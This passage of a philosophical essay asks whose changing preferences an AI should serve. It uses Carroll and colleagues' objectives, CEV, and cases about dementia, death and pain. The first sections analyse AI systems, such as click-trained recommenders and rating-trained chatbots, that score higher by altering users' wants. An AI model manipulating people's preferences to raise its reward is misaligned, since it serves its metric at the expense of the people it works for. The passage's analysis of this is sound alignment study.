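The undrugged Arneson gives ten mornings without the pill a total of 100, and ten mornings with it −1,000. The drugged Arneson ranks them in the opposite order, giving −1,000 to the mornings without the pill and 1,000 to the mornings with it.

Suppose the AI adds up the scores of whichever Arneson wakes up each morning. The first pill scores −100, because the undrugged Arneson is still there to hate it. The next nine score 100 each, so the total is 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Over *H* mornings, the comparison is

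$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200 \quad\text{against}\quad 10H$$

The pill gives the higher total when *H* is more than about 2.2, so three mornings are enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of problems in which a person has two possible selves and cannot change back. If the changed person's long-run average score would be higher than any the original could get, an AI that maximises this total and plans far enough ahead will change the person.

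If the undrugged Arneson can lower his score below −100 until he wins, the drugged Arneson can raise his in reply, and this could go on forever. So a defender of adding up can't settle the matter by saying that Arneson should have given the pill a lower score if he minded it that much. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which was the difficulty with comparing the artist and the banker.

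Carroll and colleagues first use these numbers for Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Most readers will side with the original Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The paper then uses the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. When Diana is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and dislikes it, and many readers will think she has a point. Because the two cases have the same mathematical structure, no rule based only on that structure can favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana.

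### Eight rules for whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give the AI. Applied to Arneson, who starts undrugged, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Ten mornings without / with the pill | What the AI does |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present each morning | 100 / 800 | Gives the pill |
| Final reward | The self present at the end | 100 / 1,000 | Gives the pill |
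| Initial reward | The self present at the start | 100 / −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | 100 / −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present each morning, if his wants develop as they would have without the AI | 100 / forbidden | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for one morning at a time | 10 / −100 on the first morning | Leaves him alone |
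| Privileged reward | One self that the developer treats as correct | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | 100 / vetoed | Leaves him alone |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks are trained on something like the real-time objective, and chatbots trained on users' ratings can be trained on something like the final one. An AI with either objective scores higher by making people easier to satisfy.

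Leaving Arneson alone looks right, but the objectives that lead to it fail in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, an AI with the initial-reward objective will keep him one, and will turn him back if he recovers.

Such an AI can even change the person whose wishes it is following. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. The AI urges him on, and it keeps pushing after he becomes a poet and hates it, because it still scores his life by his old ambition. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

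A myopic AI misses harm that develops slowly. For example, it may serve clickbait that people enjoy now but that will make them lose faith in everything else it recommends. An AI that looked further ahead would see this harm, but it would also have time to benefit from changing people.

The constrained objective forbids any change to how a person's wants would have developed, so it rules out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy it allows.

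ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits some influence. The AI may act only if every self the person could become would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. This protects Arneson and Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, because her tired self has a veto.

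The rule resembles a proposal by Pettigrew. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards in their own judgement, a test that Arneson's pill would pass. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested asking whether the person approves both before and after. The pill fails Pettigrew's test, and so would a treatment that a patient resisted at first but was later glad, for good reasons, to have had.

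Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward because it treats one idealised set of wishes as the standard. They see nothing wrong with this if the standard is right, but somebody has to choose it. Nobody can reach the idealised state, so the AI can't collect ratings from someone in it. Derek's case shows that an AI could satisfy the correct wishes by making the actual person miserable, unless those wishes also cover how he will feel.

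Yudkowsky's CEV relies on people's wishes about how their own wants should change, such as Arneson's wish to go on loving Sam. These wishes provide an answer to the pill that this classification leaves out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express them.

### Later work on influence

Later writers have mostly added conditions on how an AI may influence people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to govern how people's preferences change instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. People should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good information and stay within limits that guard against manipulation. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value what they have chosen, and that the way someone asks about a preference can change it.

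They conclude that a system which structures people's interactions is never neutral. This makes it harder to apply rules that compare an AI's effects with those of doing nothing. For a social network, "doing nothing" might mean showing posts chronologically, showing them at random or not existing, and each gives a different measure of the network's influence.

Keeping everyone's wants as they are would not solve the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a system which satisfies preferences it helped create is shaping people rather than serving them.

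*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes safeguards that become stricter as an AI's influence over preferences grows, including disclosure, reversibility and measures of well-being that don't depend on what people buy or click. Disclosure would stop anyone from secretly drugging Arneson's coffee. Reversibility would help less, because he could have the antidote and never want to take it. A hedonist's independent measure of well-being would favour the pill. Asking whether Arneson endorses the pill on reflection doesn't settle the matter either if his answer changes from no to yes after he takes it.

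### The pill and the machine under the four tests

The disappointment test favors the pill for Arneson and the tank for Nozick's customer, since both would be happier. The regret test can't decide about the pill, because Arneson will be glad of it if he takes it and glad of Sam if he doesn't. Conditional regret doesn't settle the matter until someone specifies which changes count. The drugged Arneson would be horrified if his old desires came back, but the undrugged Arneson might wish he had taken the pill sooner if it changed him later. The regret test counts against the tank only if conditional regret includes what the customer would feel on learning the truth.

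The pill does badly on the aim test because it defeats almost everything Arneson is trying to do, though it would serve him well if he wanted only to be satisfied. The machine likewise fails anyone who wants to write a novel. Arneson should also refuse the pill under the informed-choice test, because he refused it knowing what it would do. A hedonist has to argue that he was still missing a fact, namely how good it would feel.

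## Nothingness: choosing death, after which no one can regret

After he takes the pill, Arneson is still there to approve of it, even if his approval proves little. If he had chosen to die, nobody would be left to approve or regret. (This assumes that death ends all experience, which many religious readers will reject.)

The regret test therefore can't count against any completed choice of death. It treats a woman of ninety who is dying in pain the same as a boy of nineteen whose girlfriend has just left him, because neither will be alive to regret the choice. People who stay alive do regret things, so an AI built to minimise the regret that people actually feel would have a reason to let everyone die.

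We can tell the two cases apart only by conditional regret, by asking what the boy would have thought if he had lived another five years, or what he would have chosen on Wednesday if he had known how he would feel by the summer. Another version of Arbital's orange juice story comes close to his case. If the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, you don't help your friend by bringing it, provided that "they're not trying to poison themselves". A friend who is trying to has made no mistake about the juice, so any mistake he is making is about the life he would otherwise have had.

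### Whether dying can be bad for the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for a person consists in experience, and death ends experience. He also argued that we never exist at the same time as our own death.

If he is right, the boy loses nothing by dying. But then it is hard to say what the dying woman gains, since she won't enjoy the absence of pain. An Epicurean could answer that the pain would be bad for her if she lived, and that this is reason enough to avoid it. By the same logic, the good years the boy would have if he lived are a reason for him to stay alive.

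Most philosophers who think death can be bad for the person who dies hold some form of the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in *Death* (1970). Death is bad because of what it takes away, and we measure this by comparing two whole lives:

$$\text{badness of dying now} = V(\text{life if the person goes on}) - V(\text{life if the person dies now})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the boy's next sixty years would add 50 to the value of his life. Dying now is then bad for him by 50. If the woman's last three weeks would add −2, dying now is slightly good for her. Death can be a loss to someone who isn't around afterwards to feel it. Nagel points out that people can suffer misfortunes they never learn about, such as betrayal by a friend, and Fred's unopened box is a small example.

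The deprivation account doesn't specify whose preferences determine V. In the month after his wife's death, a widower might give the years ahead a score of −10. Five years later, with a garden and two grandchildren, he might give the same years 10. Bykvist would let the man who lives those years judge them, so the widower should live. But that method would also favour keeping him alive on Arneson's pill if the pill made him pleased enough.

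The widower is also a problem for the view, used earlier against the pill, that only the preferences a person already has should count. If he now wants only to die, saving his life satisfies none of his present preferences, and his later love for his grandchildren would merely be a new preference that somebody created and satisfied. Most people would think that love mattered a great deal. A defender can reply that someone in his state usually still wants other things, such as relief or for his children to be all right, and that death is a poor way to get them. This is often true, but I doubt that the case for saving him depends on it.

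### Whether the wish to die lasts

Researchers can't interview people who have died, but they can follow people who survived an attempt or were stopped. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people who had been physically restrained from suicide between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

*Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House, reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. In the typical study, within a year, about 16% harmed themselves again without dying and about 2% died by suicide. After more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide. A larger review by Robert Carroll, Chris Metcalfe and David Gunnell (2014), covering 177 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within one year and 3.9% within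 five.

So most people who survive such a crisis do not later die by suicide. Their risk is still far higher than other people's, which is a reason to go on helping them after the first weeks. (Anyone who is having such thoughts now should tell a doctor or someone they trust, or ring a crisis line. The crisis can pass, and nobody has to wait it out alone.)

These studies counted deaths, and a person can go on living while still wishing to die, so they don't directly measure whether the wish went away or whether anyone was glad to have survived. Many people who harm themselves never meant to die. The people Seiden traced may have been less determined than those nobody stopped, and some of them presumably recovered because they were treated. Still, if the wish to die were usually a settled judgement about one's whole life, we would expect far more of these people to have acted on it again in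 the following years.

These numbers don't apply to people with a terminal illness. Ezekiel Emanuel, Diane Fairclough and Linda Emanuel (2000) interviewed 988 terminally ill patients in the United States, about a tenth of whom were seriously considering euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. When the researchers interviewed patients again a few months later, half of those who had been considering it had changed their minds, and about as many others had begun to consider it. This is high spread in Yudkowsky's sense, although some patients may have been responding reasonably to changes in their illness.

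How much this should matter depends on what waiting would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the wish will last, *c* the cost of waiting to someone whose wish does last, and *b* the value of the life ahead to someone whose wish fades. Waiting is better on average if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c$$

For the boy, *b* is enormous and *p* is probably small, so the case for waiting is overwhelming. It would remain strong even if his wish were more likely than not to last. The dying woman has little time left, so *b* is close to zero for her, and *c* may be three weeks of pain. A rule that always favoured waiting could therefore be cruel to her, even though it would be very good for the boy.

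### Being offered the choice

In *Beyond Price*, Velleman (2015) argues that giving patients a right to choose euthanasia could harm them even if they were infallible, so that only those who would benefit from it would ever choose it. Even such patients can therefore have reason to regret being offered the choice.

He borrows the point from Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin, who showed that extra options can leave people worse off. The night cashier in a shop doesn't want to be able to open the safe, because robbers would then have a reason to threaten him. If they threaten him, he should open it, while still consistently wishing he had never been able to. A sick woman whom nobody has offered euthanasia can go on living without turning anything down. Once somebody offers it, she can go on living only by refusing, and her relatives may wonder why she did. If the pressure makes her life bad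 enough, death may become the better choice for her, although without the offer she would have been better off alive.

None of the four tests would detect this harm, because they all compare options a person already has. The harm matters for an AI that means to respect people's choices, because offering someone an option also changes their circumstances. Velleman thinks helping someone die can be justified when their dignity is irremediably compromised, but that whatever compromises it usually also impairs their ability to decide. So the patients with the strongest claim to help are often those whose consent is least reliable.

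### Margo

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described such a patient in 1991, a woman named Margo who had Alzheimer's disease. She liked to read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day, and she enjoyed painting and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, when she was fully competent, saying that if she developed dementia, she should receive no treatment for any other life-threatening illness. In his version, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. She is happy and shows no sign of wanting to die.

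Dworkin thinks respect for Margo requires withholding the antibiotics. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests. But she formed her critical interests when she could think about her life as a whole, and she thought that ending it in years of dependence would make it worse. She can no longer form a new view, so her earlier one still applies.

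Dworkin gives a similar argument about autonomy. If we let people decide for themselves only because they usually know their own interests best, we have little reason to follow the document, since Margo had never experienced dementia when she signed it. Dworkin thinks the better reason is that people are entitled to shape their lives according to their own values. He compares her to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing, then becomes deranged and begs for one. If the man would be appalled once he recovered his senses, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.

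The Witness will recover and regret the transfusion, but Margo will never recover, so if she gets the antibiotics, nobody will ever regret it. Dworkin's argument therefore depends on a strange kind of conditional regret, which Margo would feel about the treatment only if she regained abilities that she has permanently lost.

Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), doubts that the document deserves so much authority. People often sign such documents knowing little about dementia, and they can't revise them once they learn what it is like. Many people live mostly from day to day and don't think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. Dresser also raises the possibility that severe dementia changes someone so much that the earlier Margo was deciding for another person. Even if Margo is still the same person, Dresser thinks society has good reason to protect the present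 Margo, who is enjoying herself.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that values deserve more respect than passing desires, but denies that people with Alzheimer's soon lose the ability to have them. A person values something if she thinks it worth wanting and believes it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. She can do this without remembering her life as a whole. Many patients still value their families or being useful to others, and Jaworska thinks carers should help them act on those values. If Margo values her painting, her present view competes with her old one on Dworkin's own terms. If she has only likes and dislikes left, Dresser's argument still protects her but Jaworska's doesn't.

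Extrapolation doesn't give an obvious answer either. Yudkowsky worries that the volitions of people with Alzheimer's, extrapolated on their own, might be too simple to include a wish for what the rest of us would call rescue. The AI could instead model a Margo with her memory restored. She would probably remember why she signed the document, but she would also know what those afternoons with her paints were like, which she didn't know when she signed. She might stand by her decision or revoke it. Restoring her mind is also a much larger change than telling Fred where the diamond is. Yudkowsky calls this a fundamental moral question without an obvious answer, and would leave it to humankind's extrapolated volition.

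In 2016 a doctor in the Netherlands ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had asked for euthanasia in writing while she was competent. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that a doctor may follow such a request even if the patient can no longer express her will, as long as the request covers that situation, the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor meets the other conditions in Dutch law.

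The ruling gives the earlier self a good deal of authority, but it doesn't go as far as Dworkin. A doctor could hardly find that Margo, content with her sandwiches, was suffering unbearably. Under this ruling, the earlier wish can permit a death only if the present patient's condition also supports it. (The court was considering euthanasia, which is a different legal question from withholding antibiotics.)

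### An ideal adviser who recommends death

If an AI gives the informed self more authority than either Margo, it has to consider that this self might recommend death to someone whose life is perfectly good, as Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Someone who has become perfectly informed and rational might see his ordinary self as you would see yourself after severe brain damage, and decide that his ordinary self would be better off dead. crazy88 and the co-author explain that the worry is that the adviser would recommend death only because he was used to something much better, though death may sometimes be good advice. They admit that replacing the single adviser with a parliament of extrapolated selves may not help, since all the delegates could share the bias.

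A commenter posting as Eliezer under *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* suggests that the bias comes from judging outcomes as gains and losses. In experiments, people typically weigh a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 10, the adviser's life 100 and death 0. The adviser imagines falling from 100 to 10 and feels the loss of 90 as 180. He therefore scores the ordinary life at 10 − 180 = −170 and prefers death. Falling to 0 would be an even larger loss, but he doesn't count it because nobody would be left to feel it.

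The mistake in this version is counting the 180, since the ordinary person never had the better life and will never feel the loss of it. The commenter proposes making the adviser score outcomes rather than gains and losses, and giving him an accurate model of how the ordinary person would react. The adviser would then compare 10 with 0 and recommend living.

Another commenter replies that an adviser who found ordinary life so poor should ask the AI to raise the person to the adviser's level. Since the AI has already worked out how to produce the adviser, it should be able to make the same changes to the original person. This helps only if the AI can change a living person as easily as a model of one, and if the person wants to be changed. Otherwise the adviser still has to choose whether the person gets an ordinary life or dies.

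Correcting the arithmetic may not be enough, because the adviser could predict all the feelings accurately and still see no point in them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, someone who learns a language in an afternoon may not understand why a man is proud of ordering dinner in Portuguese after three years of evening classes.

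A commenter on Arbital proposes a simpler safeguard, in which idealisation adds only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then regard his ordinary self as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve the situation. The commenter allows one exception, for people who already had suicidal tendencies.

This rule works well for the man in the evening class, who could become fluent himself. But "enough time and resources" may allow almost anything, since with ten thousand years and a better brain he could perhaps become the adviser. If the rule counts only what somebody could learn in a normal lifetime, it excludes much of what CEV means by thinking faster and knowing everything the AI knows. The rule doesn't fit Margo, because she can't acquire any of the skills. And the exception covers exactly the people this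 section is about. For the widower, the safeguard ensures only that his adviser will know of every way out. That may well change the advice, since many people live on after such a crisis, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, offers a more principled limit. Your fully informed self can't want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you, and whether a desire is rational for you depends on how you could come to have it. The fully informed self's recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to you. It could not recommend death because of joys it could never explain, but if it knew that an illness would become unbearable in the spring, it could explain this and might reasonably recommend death.

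In Yudkowsky's terms, that would limit any recommendation of death to a short or medium distance. It fits his rule that positive advice from distant selves should carry little weight. A person could also decline the advice. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay that doubts whether any idealised self has special authority, points out that people can choose how much authority to give hypothetical versions of themselves. That seems right for someone who wants to live and hears that his ideal self disagrees. It is less helpful to a friend of the widower, because the widower wants to die and might decline the advice of an ideal self that wants him to live.

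### A group that prefers extinction

Everyone in an isolated community of ten thousand people might want the community to end. They could stop having children, which would leave them twenty or thirty years to change their minds and wouldn't make anyone die sooner, or they could ask an AI to kill them all painlessly tonight, after which they couldn't change their minds. Evidence about individual crises may not apply to either wish, since a group could arrive at it by argument. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), for example, the philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that humankind should gradually die out by having no children. He also thinks that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, so his argument doesn't support the request to be killed.

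Several parts of CEV would make an AI slow to grant a request for extinction. Yudkowsky's original rules for warnings and recommendations would require overwhelming agreement for such a request, because extinction is about as narrow as a future can be, but only a little agreement for warnings against it.

Those warnings would have to come from selves who exist only if the community survives. Yudkowsky writes that if people would predictably scream later, the rules should change now, but after extinction nobody would be left to scream. The AI would have to consult the people who would have lived. Most of them would probably be glad to exist, but this is weak evidence, like the academic's gladness in Oxford. If nearly all of them wished the community had ended, that would be stronger evidence, because they would be rejecting the only lives they had. But "don't let us go on" rules out almost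 every future, so by Yudkowsky's measure it would count as a recommendation, which would be a terrible result if those futures really were full of misery.

Even without those rules, Yudkowsky did not want the first procedure to begin with irreversible steps. He was thinking of rules that people could never remove. Extinction goes further, because it would leave nobody to replace any rule.

Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He says he would refuse to help people get some things even if their volitions agreed on them, and he thinks it proper for a CEV to refuse as well. He doesn't list these things, so we can only guess whether extinction is among them. Arbital later describes a check in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors can reject the result for everybody, and a second rejection shuts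 the AI down safely. But the contributors might share the wish to die out, and a shutdown wouldn't stop people from dying out without the AI's help.

The harm this caution does depends on the community's condition. If the community is healthy and merely gloomy, a delay of fifty years does it little harm and might save everything. If its members are in agony that nobody can relieve, the AI would be prolonging their suffering to keep its options open.

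### Death, dementia and extinction under the four tests

The disappointment test can favour life for the boy and the widower, who would be happier later if they lived, but it requires a way to compare happiness with having no experience at all. If having no experience counts as zero, the test favours death for the woman in pain and treatment for Margo, who is happy. By the regret test, no completed death is a mistake, and neither is the extinction of a whole community. Conditional regret counts strongly against the boy's death, but it counts against Margo's treatment only if we imagine her with abilities she will never have again.

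Death passes the aim test if the person's only aim is to stop suffering, but not if he also wants to see his children grow up. For Margo, the result depends on whether we count the aims she had when she signed the document or those she has now. By the informed-choice test, the boy should live if knowing how he would feel by the summer would change his mind, and the dying woman may already know everything she needs to. Margo knew the facts about dementia when she signed, but not how pleasant it could be. The community's request passes if its members would still make it after learning everything about the lives they were giving up, including those of descendants they would never have.

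## Pain: agreeing to suffering one will later want to stop

Someone who chooses endless pain over death could regret it forever, which can't happen to someone who chooses death. A few people say they would choose the pain anyway. The forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* asks why so few people work to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. One commenter assumed that virtually everyone would rather die than suffer indefinitely, and another replied that people differ considerably on this. In a related exchange, a participant recalled someone who would be willing to cook in a lake of lava forever to keep existing. Another asked whether this person expected to still have that preference while in the lava.

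One kind of person expects to prefer the lava to death at every moment, even while burning. Another kind expects to beg for death and accepts the lava anyway, knowing how intensely they will regret it. The participant who asked the question thought both would be horribly mistaken, though in quite different ways. The person in the story was apparently of the first kind. (The participant who told it had read the original comment almost three years earlier, and had added the word "forever".)

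If people of the first kind are wrong, they have mispredicted how they would react. A commenter under *Death vs Suffering*, a post on the same disagreement, expects that nearly everyone would rather die once their suffering passed some level, if they knew it would last for the rest of their life, and says people routinely underestimate how they would react. Someone who already expects to beg for death has predicted correctly, so the question is whether they may commit their later self to the lake.

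Suppose an AI offers each of them a button that would painlessly end their life at any time after they enter the lake. Someone who expects to go on preferring existence has little reason to refuse the button, but someone who expects to beg for death has to refuse it, because they know they would press it almost immediately. The AI can therefore grant the first person's wish without relying on their prediction, but it can grant the second person's only by ignoring everything they ask for afterwards.

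### Before, during and after childbirth

Childbirth is a much milder case that researchers can study. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia, roughly a month before the birth, at several stages of labour, and roughly a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, the women generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back. A doctor who asked only before and after the birth would have thought the women's preferences were stable.

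The discount functions in the title describe how much less something matters to a person the longer they have to wait for it. A common version is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here *A* is how much the thing matters when it arrives, *D* is the delay, and *k* sets how quickly its weight falls as the delay grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pain of labour has a weight of 10 when it comes. The satisfaction of having managed without anaesthesia has a weight of 15 and comes ten hours later, and *k* is 0.1 per hour. A month ahead, the pain has a weight of about 0.14 and the satisfaction about 0.20, so the woman plans to do without anaesthesia. When the pain arrives, its weight is 10, but the satisfaction is still ten hours off and has a weight of only 7.5, so she asks for the anaesthetic. A month later, the pain is over and has no weight for her.

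She can change her mind twice in this way without learning anything. If she had discounted both by the same percentage for each hour of delay, their ratio would have stayed the same as the pain approached, and she would have kept to her plan.

Discounting probably explains only part of the change in preference. With these figures, the woman would change her mind ten hours before the pain, but in early labour the women in the study still tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. Some of the change presumably came from the pain itself, which they could not "fore-feel", in Sidgwick's phrase, when they made their plans.

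Before the birth, the woman has had time to think and is not in pain, which is a reason to let her preference at that point decide, but she cannot yet feel what she is agreeing to. In active labour she knows exactly how bad the pain is, though it may leave her unable to think about anything else. A month later she has experienced both the pain and the birth, but preferring to have gone without the anaesthetic no longer means having to endure the pain.

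She preferred to avoid anaesthesia at two of these three times, but that majority proves little because she wasn't in severe pain at either. In an ordinary birth, the midwife should probably follow the request made in labour, because the woman is the one in pain and her loss will usually be modest if she later regrets the anaesthetic. If she asked beforehand for encouragement to hold out, the midwife can encourage her for a while first. The decision would be harder if the anaesthetic carried a serious risk that she had clearly understood before labour.

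### Choosing the longer pain from memory

People can also misjudge in hindsight how bad an experience was. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first and didn't tell the students that the trials would differ.

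Each student then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people did the same.

The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and then some more. If *d*(*t*) is the discomfort at time *t*, the total is

$$\text{total discomfort} = \int d(t)\,dt$$

and another 30 unpleasant seconds can only increase it. But earlier experiments had suggested that people largely ignore how long an episode lasts and judge it by something closer to

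$$\text{remembered discomfort} \approx \frac{d_{\text{worst}} + d_{\text{last}}}{2}$$

The students had reported their discomfort on a dial that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. If we treat the readings at 60 seconds as the worst, the second formula gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no improvement, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

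Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but on average they rated the longer one as causing less discomfort overall, which Kahneman and colleagues call "simply wrong". The researchers also doubt that the students were accepting extra pain to get a better memory. They don't believe a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water.

In another study, some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, a painful examination of the bowel. The examinations lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how patients rated them afterwards. A doctor could therefore give patients a better memory of the examination by adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to this in advance if a better memory were the only benefit, but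 that patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one next time. They leave open which preference should have authority.

This is a problem for theories that rely on a fully informed adviser, because the students had experienced both options and still chose badly. An AI could probably change their minds by showing them the two records of their discomfort, but a chart might not help with much worse pain. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp collects testimony that people cannot recall how bad severe pain was. The Victorian writer Harriet Martineau, who had a uterine tumour, reported that her pain felt new every time, and that within a few hours she could imagine it no better than a healthy person could. Sidgwick found it easier to recall the dread of seasickness than the nausea. Yet he considered, though did not finally accept, a definition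 of a person's good that requires people to imagine such experiences fully.

Crisp adds that people care less about suffering once it is over. Someone whose torture is behind them is more likely to call their life worthwhile than someone whose torture is still to come, even if both lives contain the same amounts of torture and happiness. A mother who says a month after giving birth that she would rather have done without the anaesthetic may be expressing what she values most, but her judgement may also be affected by her fading memory of the pain and by the fact that the birth gave her a baby.

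### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man who plans his life sensibly except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, pain bothers him as much as on any other day. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels it, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

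No amount of information would correct the man's mistake, so his choice passes the informed-choice test. Parfit uses such cases against what he calls the Deliberative Theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims they would have if they knew the facts, thought clearly and were free of distorting influences. A defender could say that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the defender has already decided on other grounds that the indifference is irrational. If it is a prediction about how people think, it may be false, and even if it is true, the theory still doesn't explain what is wrong with the indifference.

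Extrapolated volition also depends on who people wish they were, but this would help only if the man wished he cared about Tuesdays.

A man who agrees to have a painful operation on Tuesday will regret his choice that day, but by Wednesday the operation will be over and he may be cheerful. His choice would pass a test based on how he felt about it on most days of the week, but only because the pain was brief, so counting days is a poor way to settle a conflict between regrets.

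Nobody is quite like this man, but many people care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines someone with a cruder version of this attitude, who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This person would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks of pain in eleven months' time. In *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit discusses real people who postpone an ordeal even though it will then be worse. He says the delay gives them no reason to do so, because the pain will be just as bad when it comes and just as much theirs.

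Discounting the future can make it seem reasonable to accept endless pain in exchange for some good years first. Suppose somebody can have thirty good years followed by torment forever, and a year of torment is as bad as a good year is good, though it would surely be far worse. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the thirty good years add up to about 20 and all the torment afterwards to only about 13. The person therefore accepts, but regrets it from the thirty-first year onwards.

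### Freud's reason for refusing painkillers

Choosing the worse of two pains isn't always irrational. In Parfit's examples, a person might do it as penance, to become tougher, to strengthen their will, or because they think suffering brings wisdom. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has no such purpose when he chooses the worse pain.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, Parfit discusses Sigmund Freud, who refused painkilling drugs near the end of his life. Freud preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Parfit accepts that euphoria is more pleasant. But he argues that if the best state of mind for someone is the one they prefer, thinking in torment was better for Freud.

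Freud held this preference while he was in pain. He could have changed his mind and taken the drugs on any day, so he was like the person who accepts the lava along with the button. His example supports letting people choose pain for a reason, but not ignoring someone who has begun to beg for relief.

A pregnant woman might tell her midwife that whatever she asks for in labour will come from the pain, and that she doesn't want it to count. Yudkowsky's proposal allows this, because a person's volition includes only the desires they want included. But Parfit argues that if we ignored every desire people would rather not have, we would have to conclude that great pain isn't bad for them. Anyone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire to be out of that state, because without the desire the state would not be painful.

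Parfit proposes relying instead on global preferences, which are about your life, or part of it, considered as a whole. He imagines that somebody gives you an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy, though neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction has made your life better. But you didn't want to become an addict and you wish you weren't one, and Parfit thinks these global preferences should determine whether your life is better.

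In the childbirth case, this approach seems to favour the woman's earlier plan over her later plea. But Parfit lets the global preference override the morning desires because you already considered them when forming it. A woman who has never given birth cannot fully consider the pain of labour in advance. A woman who has given birth before is better placed to do so if she remembers the pain accurately, but nobody can fully consider endless burning in advance.

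### Letting the sufferer decide

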